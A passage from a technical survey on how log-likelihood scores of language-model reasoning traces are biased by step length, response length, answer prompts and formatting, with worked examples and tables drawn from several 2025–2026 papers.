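| "Wait, hold on, in triangle ABC…" | 58 | −6.68 | −0.41 | −0.30 |

These examples only partly support the explanation, because most of each gap comes from tokens after the first. Removing the first token narrows the gap between the two "But again" steps from 1.74 to 1.18 nats, and between the two "Wait" steps from 1.45 to 1.19. In the 8-token step, the second token scores −4.38 and the third −2.46. Four hand-picked steps can't show how common this is, but they suggest that short steps are less predictable throughout, not only at the start. Wang and colleagues leave open whether there are deeper confounders.

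The source of a response also affects its score. The selected responses were shorter overall, at about 9,800 tokens against 15,400 for the rest, even though longer responses had higher means within each source model. The likely reason is that the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces writes longer steps, and its responses scored well above the other models' at every length. A rule that ranks by the mean will therefore pick mostly from that one source. Wang and colleagues report that the uncorrected methods select too many responses from a single source, and that this is why the resulting students do badly.

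### Two corrections

Let $m$ be the ordinary mean, $f$ the average log-probability of the first tokens of steps, and $d$ the average for all other tokens. Let $z = |S|/|o|$ be the share of tokens that open a step, where $|S|$ is the number of steps and $|o|$ is the number of tokens.

The simpler correction ignores first tokens and ranks responses by

$$d=\frac{1}{|o|-|S|}\sum_{l=1}^{|S|}\sum_{t\ge 2}\log P(s_{l,t}\mid \text{all earlier text}).$$

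This throws away whatever useful information the first tokens carry. The second correction keeps them and removes only the estimated effect of their share. It fits the regression

$$m=\beta_1 f+\beta_2 d+\gamma z+\epsilon$$

by least squares and then ranks responses by $m-\gamma z$. The last column below gives $\gamma$ when Wang and colleagues added the total length of the response to the regression.

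| Source of responses | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ with total length added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.077 | 0.919 | −0.284 | −0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.068 | 0.929 | −0.529 | −0.043 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.066 | 0.943 | −0.226 | −0.158 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.068 | 0.938 | −1.284 | −1.166 |
| All four | 0.066 | 0.944 | −0.680 | not given |

With $\gamma=-0.680$, a response whose first-token share is 0.05 higher loses 0.034 nats per token, which reduces the typical token probability by 3.3%. For gpt-oss-120b, the reduction is 6.2%.

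These coefficients need careful reading, because the mean is already an exact function of the other three quantities:

$$m=zf+(1-z)d.$$

The regression approximates this formula with a straight line. Because few tokens open a step, the arithmetic would produce a small $\beta_1$ and a large $\beta_2$ whether or not first tokens should count for less, though Wang and colleagues take this pattern as a further sign that they should. When $f$ and $d$ stay fixed, the true effect of the share is $f-d$, which is −6.2 in the worked example, about nine times the fitted effect of −0.680. Subtracting the fitted effect would narrow the gap between the 8-token and 60-token means only from 0.67 to 0.60, while dropping the first tokens closes it completely.

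Real first tokens are probably less extreme on average than the invented −6.5, so the regression may remove more of the bias in practice. But its main coefficient is unstable. For Qwen3-32B's responses, it shrinks to a twelfth of its size when the regression includes one more variable, so it is hard to interpret as the causal effect of step length, even if the resulting score is useful.

And the score does seem useful. After either correction, the selected and rejected responses had much more similar step lengths. Wang and colleagues then trained four students on the 4,000 responses that each rule selected. These are the accuracies on AIME 2024 (AIME24 for short):

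| Student | Highest mean | Highest Local LP | First tokens dropped | Share regressed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.66% | 19.16% | 30.00% | 31.66% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.83% | 34.16% | 41.66% | 45.00% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 59.16% | 61.66% | 69.16% | 71.66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.50% | 17.50% | 24.16% | 28.33% |

Qwen3-4B-Base also scored higher on science questions after training on the regression selection, reaching 35.35% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 29.16% after training on the Local LP selection.

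### How much of the gain is due to likelihood?

A better student does not prove that the corrected likelihood found better reasoning. If it did, choosing the responses with the lowest corrected scores should produce a poor student. Wang and colleagues ran this test with the regression score. On AIME24, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 29.16% when trained on the lowest-scoring responses, compared with 31.66% on the highest-scoring ones and 19.16% on those chosen by Local LP. So four fifths of the improvement over Local LP remained when they reversed the ranking.

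With 30 problems and four attempts at each, those percentages are 35, 38 and 23 correct answers out of 120. A difference of three answers could easily be luck, but in all 16 comparisons, across four students and four mathematics tests, the lowest corrected scores beat Local LP and the highest beat the lowest. On average, the lowest scores gained 7.5 points over Local LP and the highest gained 11.0. Some of the benefit therefore does depend on preferring probable text, as Wang and colleagues argue, but that part is about 3.5 of the 11 points.

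What produced the rest? The results for Qwen3-4B-Base include some rules that use no probabilities at all:

| How the training responses were chosen | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean log-likelihood | 15.83% | 59.40% |
| Shortest responses | 20.83% | 71.20% |
| Highest Local LP | 20.83% | 71.60% |
| Random, spread evenly over the four sources | 24.16% | 73.20% |
| Longest responses | 26.66% | 77.80% |
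| Lowest corrected score | 28.33% | 77.40% |
| Highest corrected score | 30.83% | 80.00% |

Both uncorrected rules did worse than a random mixture of sources, so part of the correction's benefit comes from removing a bias that had filled the training set with one model's writing. Randomly mixing the sources closes 3.3 points of the 10-point gap between Local LP and the highest corrected score on AIME25, and 1.6 points of the 8.4-point gap on MATH500.

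Training on the responses with the lowest corrected scores also beat training on the random mixture, by about 4 points on each test. This is hard to explain if the score measures the quality of training data, because a random sample should then fall between the two extremes. The amount of text may explain the result. Every rule kept the same number of responses, but the uncorrected rules kept short ones. Based on the average lengths above, their training sets held about 30% fewer tokens than a random selection would. Picking the longest responses did nearly as well as picking the lowest corrected scores, which fits this explanation, but it remains a guess because Wang and colleagues don't report how long the responses in the corrected selections were. Selecting for length doesn't reliably help either. When Yang and colleagues selected the longest trace for each problem, two of their students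 did better than with random traces and three did worse.

Just and colleagues got a different result from the lowest-score test. Their student did worse with the lowest Local LP traces than with random ones. Selecting the highest-scoring traces also beat random choice by 7.5 points, while in the table above Local LP does worse than random choice. The two experiments used different students and different pools of teachers, and Wang and colleagues included gpt-oss-120b, whose responses had by far the largest $\gamma$. Whether Local LP helps seems to depend heavily on which models wrote the candidates.

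A cleaner test would fix the number of responses from each source and the total number of training tokens, then compare high scores with low ones. The experiment with thirds of a single teacher's traces comes closest, and likelihood did help there. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) also has a suitable design because it pairs each question with several candidate responses from the same teacher.

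### When a preference for short traces is useful

Not everyone wants to remove the effect of length. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, present a method for choosing among several responses that a model has written to the same question. For a trace $r$ with final answer $y$, and an answer prompt $u$, the score is

$$\log P(r\mid q)+\log P(y\mid q,r,u).$$

Both terms are plain sums. With six responses per question, the method beat a majority vote in most comparisons. On AIME24, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 47.8% with the method and 38.9% with the majority vote.

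In long traces, the trace term affects the score far more than the answer term does. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about the MATH500 problems, its correct traces averaged −419 nats and its wrong ones −587, a difference of 168, while the answer term differed by only 2.4. Leang and colleagues see the answer term as decisive mainly when the traces have similar likelihoods.

They call the score's sensitivity to length "a desirable property", because long traces often continue without making progress. As evidence, they tracked the likelihood of the final answer, sentence by sentence, through Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME24. In the highest-scoring traces, which were about 650 sentences long, it rose steadily from about −9.5 nats to a peak near −0.5. In the lowest-scoring traces, which were about 1,700 sentences long, it fluctuated between −5 and −7 without settling. They also report that a 7-billion-parameter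 model got 92.7% of its AIME25 traces right when they were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, but only 14.1% when they exceeded 10,000. This second comparison pools easy and hard problems, so it is little help in judging which of six responses to one problem is right.

The more relevant evidence is what happens when they divide the trace's log-likelihood by its length. Using that term alone to choose among responses, the three reasoning models they tested scored as follows:

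| Model | AIME24, sum | AIME24, mean | MATH500, sum | MATH500, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 66.6% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.8% | 54.4% | 72.9% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 67.8% | 79.2% | 80.0% |

The sum did better than the mean in every comparison on the hard competition problems, but the mean did slightly better in two of the three comparisons on the easier set. For models without long reasoning, the choice hardly mattered, since the version of the full score with a length-normalised trace term did better in 20 of 40 comparisons.

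Leang and colleagues recommend the sum as the default and the normalised version for weaker models that ramble. This advice is puzzling, since averaging removes the sum's penalty on rambling traces. It would make sense if weaker models also ramble when they reach correct answers.

Leang and colleagues omit an obvious comparison, a rule that always picks the shortest trace. As an earlier section showed, length alone can separate right from wrong answers to competition problems very well, so this rule might match the sum on AIME24 without using any probabilities. They do give an arithmetic example in which the correct trace is 67 tokens longer than the wrong one and still scores 105.9 nats higher. The score is therefore not purely a count of tokens, but one example can't show how often the difference matters.

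Whether to correct for length depends on the purpose of the score. Someone choosing among a model's answers to one question may only want the right one. If wrong answers to that kind of question tend to be longer, summing over tokens helps because it favors short traces, and correcting for length could make the choices worse. The link between length and error can weaken or reverse, so it needs rechecking for each new model and type of problem.

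The case for correcting for length is much stronger when selecting training data, because nearly all the candidates have already passed an answer check. Length can no longer help weed out wrong answers, and step length mostly reflects which model wrote the trace. The case is stronger still for an evaluator who wants to claim that one piece of reasoning is better than another, because merging two sentences into one can raise the uncorrected score without improving the reasoning.

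## Holding the scored text fixed

In suffix control, an evaluator scores the same text twice and changes only what comes before it, instead of correcting a score for length and wording. The evaluator splits the trace after the piece under study. That piece is the prefix, and everything after it is the suffix. The model scores the suffix once with the prefix in context and once without it. The suffix-only gap is the per-token log-likelihood with the prefix minus the per-token log-likelihood without it. Both passes score the same tokens, so the gap cannot come from a difference in the length of the scored text or its steps.

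### Why not compare whole traces?

A more obvious method is to score the whole trace, delete the prefix, score what remains and subtract. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates both gaps for a model that often starts its trace by restating the question. Some algebra shows how the two gaps differ.

Let the prefix have $m$ tokens and the suffix $n$. Let $a$ be the mean log-likelihood of the prefix, $b$ that of the suffix with the prefix in context, and $c$ that of the suffix without it. The whole trace has a mean of $(ma+nb)/(m+n)$ and the trimmed trace has a mean of $c$, so the whole-trace gap is

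$$\frac{ma+nb}{m+n}-c=\frac{(m+n)b+m(a-b)}{m+n}-c=(b-c)+\frac{m}{m+n}(a-b).$$

The first term, $b-c$, is the suffix-only gap. The second term is positive whenever the prefix is easier to predict than the suffix, whether or not the prefix affects the later reasoning.

Copied text is very easy to predict. Here are three invented prefixes of 60 tokens, each followed by a 140-token suffix with $c=-0.45$:

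| Prefix | $a$ | $b$ | Suffix-only gap | Second term | Whole-trace gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied question, no effect on the suffix | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Copied question, suffix becomes less likely | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.05 | +0.135 | +0.085 |
| Unexpected idea, suffix becomes more likely | −1.50 | −0.35 | +0.10 | −0.345 | −0.245 |

The whole-trace gap ranks the three prefixes in almost the reverse of the right order, because the two questions move up for being copied and the idea moves down for being unexpected.

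The gap also depends on how much text follows. In the first row, the prefix makes up 30% of the trace. If the suffix had only 40 tokens, with the same means, the prefix would make up 60% and the gap would double to 0.24. With a 1,940-token suffix it would shrink to 0.012. Right answers tend to come with shorter traces, so a copied question that did nothing at all could still show a larger whole-trace gap in right answers than in wrong ones. (In Hao and colleagues' data, the whole-trace gap was indeed larger for right answers, while the suffix-only gap was larger for wrong ones.)

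If the evaluator computes the suffix-only gap by deleting the prefix as text and retokenising the remainder, the first word may split differently, and the two passes would then score different tokens. Reusing the original token sequence avoids this. A second model with a different vocabulary can't use that sequence, but the evaluator can tokenise the suffix once for that model and use the same tokens in both passes.

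### Why a useless prefix can still score well

Suffix control has its own bias, in favor of the original prefix. The model usually generated the suffix from that prefix, and text tends to be more probable in the context it was generated from.

Let $P$ be the model's distribution over suffixes with the prefix in context, and $Q$ its distribution without it. If the model sampled the suffix $s$ from $P$, the expected difference in total log-likelihood is

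$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\left[\log P(s)-\log Q(s)\right]=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The proof uses only the fact that $\log x\le x-1$:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s P(s)\log\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}\le\sum_s P(s)\left(\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}-1\right)=\sum_s Q(s)-\sum_s P(s)=0.$$

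*Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) derives the same result for a single word by comparing the probability of the rest of a text with and without that word in the context.

To see what this means for an evaluator, take the earlier problem about a circle with a diameter of 10 cm. Suppose that the model can write only two suffixes, a right solution and a wrong one. Without any prefix, it writes the right one 60% of the time. After the false sentence "The radius is 10 cm", it writes the right one only 5% of the time. The expected gap is

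$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.40}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.60}=0.70\text{ nats}.$$

The average gap is well above zero even though the prefix has ruined the model's chances of success. A prefix that only made the model continue in French would also score well. A positive average therefore shows only that the prefix changed what the model wrote, not that it helped.

The sign of the gap even depends on whether the model saw the false sentence when it sampled the suffixes. If it had sampled them without the sentence, and the evaluator then added the sentence and scored them again, the expected gap would be 0.60 ln(0.05/0.60) + 0.40 ln(0.95/0.40), or −1.14 nats. By the same argument, the expected gap in this version can never be positive, so even an excellent prefix would seem to do harm.

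Some methods use the divergence itself as a score. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) rates how critical a step is by the divergence between the model's distributions after and before it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model starts out undecided. A step that raises the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 has a divergence of 0.37 nats, and so does a step that lowers it to 0.1. The paper avoids having to tell such steps apart by assuming that every step is correct and that a correct step can't reduce accuracy. The second assumption is doubtful, because Bachmann and colleagues found a valid inequality that made most of a model's completions go wrong.

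The divergence is better suited to measuring change. *TokenSqueeze* (2025), a method for compressing reasoning, uses it to measure how much rewriting a step alters the text the model would produce next. At each position of a continuation, it compares the next-token distributions that follow from the original and rewritten steps, then adds up the divergences. When shortening a trace, a low total is desirable because it means the rewrite barely changes the rest of the reasoning.

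### When the guarantee fails

The proof requires the text to be sampled from the same probabilities that later score it, but researchers often sample differently. Ballon and colleagues generated their Qwen3 traces at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They then recorded the probabilities without either adjustment.

The extreme case is greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most likely next token. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) generated their reasoning this way in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. Greedy decoding produces one fixed suffix for each prefix, so there is no average over samples and the gap can be negative. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.4 with the prefix and 0.9 without it, the gap at that token is ln(0.4/0.9), or −0.81.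 The gap at a token can be negative only if the model's top probability is lower with the prefix than without it, because the chosen token's probability without the prefix can't exceed the top probability there. Much of the bias therefore remains under greedy decoding, even though the guarantee no longer holds.

Averaging per token can also reverse the sign. Suppose the model writes either a 10-token suffix or a 100-token one. Without the prefix it writes each half the time, and with the prefix it writes the long one 80% of the time.

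| Suffix | Share with the prefix | Gap in total | Gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 20% | −0.916 | −0.0916 |
| 100 tokens | 80% | +0.470 | +0.0047 |
| Average | | +0.193 | −0.015 |

The total gap is positive, as it must be, but dividing each gap by its own length gives the short suffix far more influence, which can change the sign of the average. This can't happen when all the suffixes have the same length. Otherwise, an evaluator can preserve the sign by adding up the total gaps over all traces and dividing once by the total number of tokens.

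Splitting the traces by outcome also removes the guarantee for each group. In the circle example, the false sentence has a gap of +0.87 nats on wrong solutions and −2.48 on right ones. The second figure shows that the false sentence does harm, because it measures whether the prefix makes a *good* continuation more likely. The sign of the gap is also not guaranteed for a solution that the model did not write, such as one from a textbook, so the gap carries some information about quality. The textbook solution may still sound unlike the model, but its style is the same in both passes.

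### The opening that deletion leaves behind

Removing a prefix can also leave the suffix with an unnatural first sentence. For example, "So the area is 25π" is reasonable after a sentence about the radius but odd at the start of a trace. The model assigns those words a low probability when the prefix is missing, which increases the gap.

If each of the first five tokens of a 100-token suffix loses 3 nats and the other 95 are unaffected, the suffix-only gap is 0.15 nats per token, all of it from the join. Plotting the gap by position would show this, as would leaving the suffix's first sentence out of both scores. An evaluator can also replace the prefix with another plausible opening instead of deleting it, although the replacement has its own effects.

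Nikankin and colleagues face a similar problem when they delete steps from the middle of a trace. They check that the remaining text is still something the model might plausibly write, using a score that they call attainability. For a shortened trace $T$, a full trace $o$, a question $x$ and a short text $d$ that states the correct answer immediately, it is

$$\text{attainability}(T)=1-\frac{\text{PPL}(T\mid x)-\text{PPL}(o\mid x)}{\text{PPL}(d\mid x)-\text{PPL}(o\mid x)},$$

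where PPL is perplexity. The full trace scores 1 and the immediate answer scores 0. They accept a shortened trace only if it scores at least 0.8. If the full trace had a perplexity of 1.5 and the immediate answer 11.5, a shortened trace with a perplexity of 3 would score 0.85 and pass. Since perplexity is an average, though, a long trace could pass with one very awkward join in it.

### Ending every trace with the same question

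The most common fixed ending, much shorter than a suffix, is the answer prompt that makes a model respond partway through a trace. Every partial trace gets the same ending, and the divergence argument doesn't apply because the reference answer is not sampled from the model. But the measurement now depends on the answer prompt.

For the Qwen3 models, Ballon and colleagues appended a sentence saying that time is limited and that the solution must come from the thinking so far, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. They read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token. They repeated the experiment with the marker alone and got the same overall pattern. For the gpt-oss models, they closed the analysis section of the output and opened the final-answer section.

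Nikankin and colleagues used problems with open-ended answers and appended text such as "So the answer is" and the opening of a boxed expression, the format that mathematical models often use for final answers. They drew five completions and counted a shortened trace as sufficient if at least four were correct. This test is noisy. A shortened trace with a true success rate of 60% would pass about a third of the time, while one with a 90% rate would fail about 8% of the time.

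Prompting for an answer can also undervalue a trace by interrupting it. In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model for a trial answer after each step of its reasoning on olympiad problems. When consecutive trial answers first agreed, they were right 46.0% of the time. If the model continued reasoning, its final answers were right 56.4% of the time, so even a repeated trial answer was a poor guide to the final one.

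Ballon and colleagues found a larger difference when they gave gpt-oss-120b partial traces that had led the much smaller Qwen3-4B to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond. With the same partial traces, the larger model was right 25.5% of the time when it had to answer at once and 62.2% when it could continue reasoning first. An evaluator who used only the answer prompt would conclude that the larger model could rarely recover from these traces, although it could recover from most of them by reasoning further.

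### Steps that give the answer away

A trace often includes its answer before the end. The model then only has to copy that answer when prompted for it, so the steps that contain the answer get the credit.

Nikankin and colleagues call these shortcut steps. They remove any step that states the answer or is enough to produce it by itself, and exclude the trace if the remaining steps no longer lead to the answer. To confirm that the reasoning is needed, they keep only problems where the model gets at least four of five attempts wrong when it has to answer immediately. Finally, they keep only the shortest opening part of the trace that is enough to reach the answer, which discards later verification.

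This procedure sometimes removes real reasoning. For example, "Half of 10 is 5, and π times 5 squared is 25π" states the answer but also does the whole calculation. Excluding traces that fail without their shortcut steps also favours problems where the model repeats itself, since only those traces still succeed without the sentence that completes the solution. An alternative is to keep the step and delete only the words that state the result.

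Most of the steps left after this cleaning could also be removed. Nikankin and colleagues ranked steps using the model's internal activity and cut the traces to an average of 18–31% of their length, depending on the model and dataset, while the answer prompt still produced the correct answer. But removing steps in random order did nearly as well, leaving 22–33%. This suggests that many different subsets of a trace can support the same answer. The noisy five-sample test could also contribute, because trying many deletions gives many chances to accept a bad one.

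### Where the answer appears

Where a trace states its answer can determine which part of the trace seems to matter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) studied corruption tests, in which researchers insert errors into part of a solution and measure how far a model's accuracy falls when it reads the corrupted version. The solutions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". The corruption changed numbers by one and swapped operations such as plus and minus.

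With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the first or middle third of the solution did not reduce accuracy, but corrupting the final third reduced it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line and left the other steps alone, corrupting the final third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original drop therefore came from changing the stated answer, rather than from corrupting important reasoning at the end.

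A second experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Reasoning | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Wrong | 95% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wrong | 99% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning, which changes accuracy by only 1–5 points. But that range comes from cases where the answer line is correct and accuracy is already close to its maximum. When the answer line is wrong, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. The answer line still has more influence, but the models use the reasoning considerably when the two conflict.

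Larger models were harder to mislead. When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 models correct reasoning with a wrong final line, the 7-billion-parameter version followed the wrong line 59% of the time, the 14-billion version 6% and the 32-billion version 1%. A more forceful wrong line misled the 7-billion version every time. Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong final line 69% of the time when the solution was its own and 63% when it was supplied, a difference that chance could explain.

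Position also had a large effect. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the last line to a header above the question, the 7-billion-parameter version followed it only 2% of the time. In a separate set of 60 synthetic problems whose solutions never state the answer, adding a line with the correct answer raised accuracy from 17% to 57% without changing the steps.

When the answer line is removed, the text that replaces it can also change the result. Garcia first used the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With it, the 7-billion-parameter version put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral replacement, "The calculation above gives the result.", avoided most of that problem, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% for the original solutions. Garcia attributes the fall to the loss of the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the header experiment,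 where the same model got 94% right, also without a correct answer line. The prompts differed in other ways, but the replacement sentence may have caused much of the fall.

Garcia recommends three checks for any study of this kind:

- Show that the model does significantly better with the solution than with the question alone.
- Record where the solutions state their answers.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

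Garcia also advises repeating the test without the answer line. Given the trouble with the replacement sentences, it would be sensible to try at least two of them, and also to delete the line without replacing it.

These experiments measured accuracy, but the same problem affects answer likelihood. When Garcia gave a model increasingly long parts of a correct solution and asked for the answer each time, accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 77% after four and 99% with the complete solution. An evaluator who attributed each rise to the newly added text would credit 22 percentage points to the end of the solution, which contains the answer line.

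### Endings that don't end the reasoning

Many answer prompts include an end-of-thinking marker, a special token that the model normally writes when it finishes reasoning. Inserting one does not always make the model stop. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker early, and the model sometimes kept reasoning in its answer and later wrote a second marker.

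How often this happened depended on the model. Two methods for choosing where to stop were tested, and the rates were averaged over five benchmarks. Rates were 1–3% for Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, 16% and 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained the same way, and 34% and 23% for QwQ-32B. In an analysis of the 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the second marker never appeared when the model had ended its own reasoning. It was uncommon when the early stop removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when the stop removed more than nine tenths.

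This is a serious problem for measuring partial traces, because an evaluator who samples an answer may credit the partial trace with reasoning that came later. On AIME 2024, when the 14-billion-parameter model resumed its reasoning under one of the stopping methods, it wrote a median of 4,674 tokens before the second marker. The extra reasoning can also improve the answer. Koh and colleagues took 99 cases where the model had resumed reasoning on mathematics problems and increased its attention to the inserted marker, which prevented most of the resumptions. Accuracy across the 99 cases fell from 91.9% to 79.8%.

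They also tried simpler remedies on the same model, averaged here over the five benchmarks:

| Change to the prompt or output | Accuracy | Second marker appears | Tokens after the inserted marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| Insert the marker twice | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| Add a transition phrase before the marker | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| Add the opening of a boxed answer after it | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
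| Forbid a second marker | 69.4% | 0.0% | 2,189 |

Forbidding the second marker makes the answers longer and less accurate, so counting markers is not enough to show that the reasoning has stopped. The boxed opening is the most useful remedy for an evaluator because it leaves the least room for further reasoning, but it suits only tasks with short answers. Whatever the prompt, it makes sense to report how many tokens the model wrote before its answer and to set a strict limit.

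### How formatting made Qwen3-8B choose A

Reading the answer from the next token keeps the model from reasoning further before it answers. But this assumes that the model is about to write an answer letter, and in Ballon and colleagues' experiments Qwen3-8B often wasn't. Its accuracy rose as they gave it more of its trace, then dropped sharply between 90% and the full trace. Taken at face value, that drop would mean that the last tenth of the reasoning did serious harm.

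The cause was formatting. About 27% of Qwen3-8B's full traces led to a boxed expression instead of a bare letter, and in those cases the model's most probable letter was usually A. These are the results for MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 questions with up to ten options each, and GPQA Diamond, which has four:

| Benchmark | Chose A, boxed | Chose A, other | Accuracy, boxed | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
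| MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 11.4% | 33.6% | 71.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.2% | 16.5% | 44.2% | 50.8% |

With the full trace, about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's next-token probability went to tokens that were not answer letters. This is roughly what we would expect if the model were almost certain to open a box in the affected cases. In such cases, the evaluator compares letters that all have tiny probabilities and counts whichever is slightly more likely as the model's answer, even if the model would have put a different letter inside the box.

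The error was large enough to change the ranking of the models. On MMLU-Pro with full traces, Qwen3-8B scored 61.1%, below the smaller Qwen3-4B at 69.7%. Without the boxed cases, Qwen3-8B scored 71.6% and Qwen3-4B 70.6%. This comparison is imperfect because the two models are no longer scored on the same questions, and boxed answers may be more common on mathematical ones, but it suggests that formatting explains most of the difference.

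Comparing two answer prompts might not catch this. Ballon and colleagues' two prompts for Qwen3 both ended with the same marker, and neither specified a format for the letter. They found the problem by measuring accuracy at every tenth of the trace and recording how much probability fell outside the answer letters. Where that share is high, the evaluator can add the opening of the box to the answer prompt, so that the letter becomes the natural next token. The evaluator can also change the order of the options, because a model that keeps choosing A after the correct answer has moved is not responding to the reasoning.

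## Separating length from content

Suffix control keeps the scored text the same, but the two contexts still differ in length. If removing a 60-token passage makes the suffix less probable, the passage may have supplied a useful idea, or the model may have benefited from 60 extra tokens of processing. Comparisons between whole traces have a similar problem, since length also correlates with difficulty and error. Length control is any method that compares texts of equal length or removes the statistical effect of length. The usual methods, from weakest to strongest, are sorting traces by length, subtracting a fitted length trend, comparing matched pairs, and replacing text with other text of the same length.

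### Sorting traces by length

The simplest method, stratification, sorts traces into length bins and tests the score within each bin. If a likelihood score separates right answers from wrong ones overall but not among traces of similar length, it was mostly measuring length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of a model's uncertainty and reports its performance with and without length control. It calls this an emerging practice and cites work that recomputes uncertainty metrics within bins of output word count.

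Stratification removes the differences in length between bins, but not the smaller differences within each bin or the effects of other factors that vary with length, especially question difficulty. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided each model's answers to the MATH500 problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces fell from 91.1% to 24.4%, while QwQ-32B's fell by only about 27 percentage points. The paper concludes that an unusually long trace is a sign of struggle in the first two models but not in QwQ-32B. However, the groups contain different mixes of problems, so difficulty probably explains some of the decline.

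*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) deals with difficulty more carefully. It measures how many standard deviations each trace's length is from the mean length of correct traces for the same question, and it analyses easy, partially solvable and very hard questions separately. Length hardly mattered for the easy and very hard questions. For the partially solvable ones, accuracy was highest when traces were at or slightly below the mean correct length, and lower when they were shorter or longer than that.

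Part of that peak may come from the scale itself. If a question has only two correct traces, each must lie 0.71 standard deviations from their mean, while wrong traces can lie anywhere, so the extreme bins fill with wrong traces even if length is irrelevant. Using the mean and standard deviation of all the traces would avoid this.

### Subtracting the length trend

Regression replaces the bins with a line. The evaluator fits the score $x$ to the logarithm of the length $n$ and keeps only the residual, the part that the line does not predict:

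$$\tilde x_i=x_i-(\hat\alpha+\hat\beta\log n_i).$$

This removes any linear relationship between the score and log length, but not curved relationships or any effect of difficulty on the score that doesn't act through length.

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, used this method to look for reasoning that a model does not write out. They gave two versions of Qwen3-4B, Thinking and Instruct, the same questions with an instruction to reason step by step, with an instruction to give only the answer, and with neither instruction (the neutral prompt). They measured six features of each response, such as its average token entropy and whether the model gave the same answer to a reworded question. Their score is positive when the neutral response resembles the step-by-step response more than the answer-only one.

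Several of these features depend on length, so Singh and colleagues replaced each feature with its residual on log output length. They also included two control tasks that should need no hidden reasoning, single-step arithmetic ("What is 8×6?") and factual lookup ("How many states are in the US?"). These are the scores from one of their two software set-ups, with 50 questions per task:

| Task | Thinking, raw | Thinking, adjusted | Instruct, raw | Instruct, adjusted |
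|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 2.57 | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.29 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Factual lookup | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

The raw score is clearly contaminated, because the Thinking model's raw score on simple lookup is higher than the Instruct model's on GSM8K. Across both set-ups, five of the eight control scores were significantly positive before adjustment and one was afterwards. That one was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

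The adjustment has a weak point, though, because the prompts produced outputs of very different lengths. On StrategyQA, the answer-only outputs were five or six tokens long, while the middle 90% of the Instruct model's neutral outputs ran from 137 to 562 tokens in the set-up shown above. The adjusted score therefore relies on the straight line being correct across a wide gap in length that contains no data. Singh and colleagues also split the GSM8K questions into thirds by the length of the step-by-step response. The score was positive in all six groups and significant in five. This is a useful check on differences between questions, but within each question the answer-only output is still far shorter than the others.

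### When adjustment removes a real effect

Good reasoning sometimes takes more tokens. Suppose that half of a model's traces for a question include a check of the answer, which adds 200 tokens and raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. Length also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens and no effect on accuracy. If an evaluator fits accuracy to length, the slope is

$$\frac{0.2\times200\times0.25}{200^2\times0.25+100^2}=0.0005\text{ per token},$$

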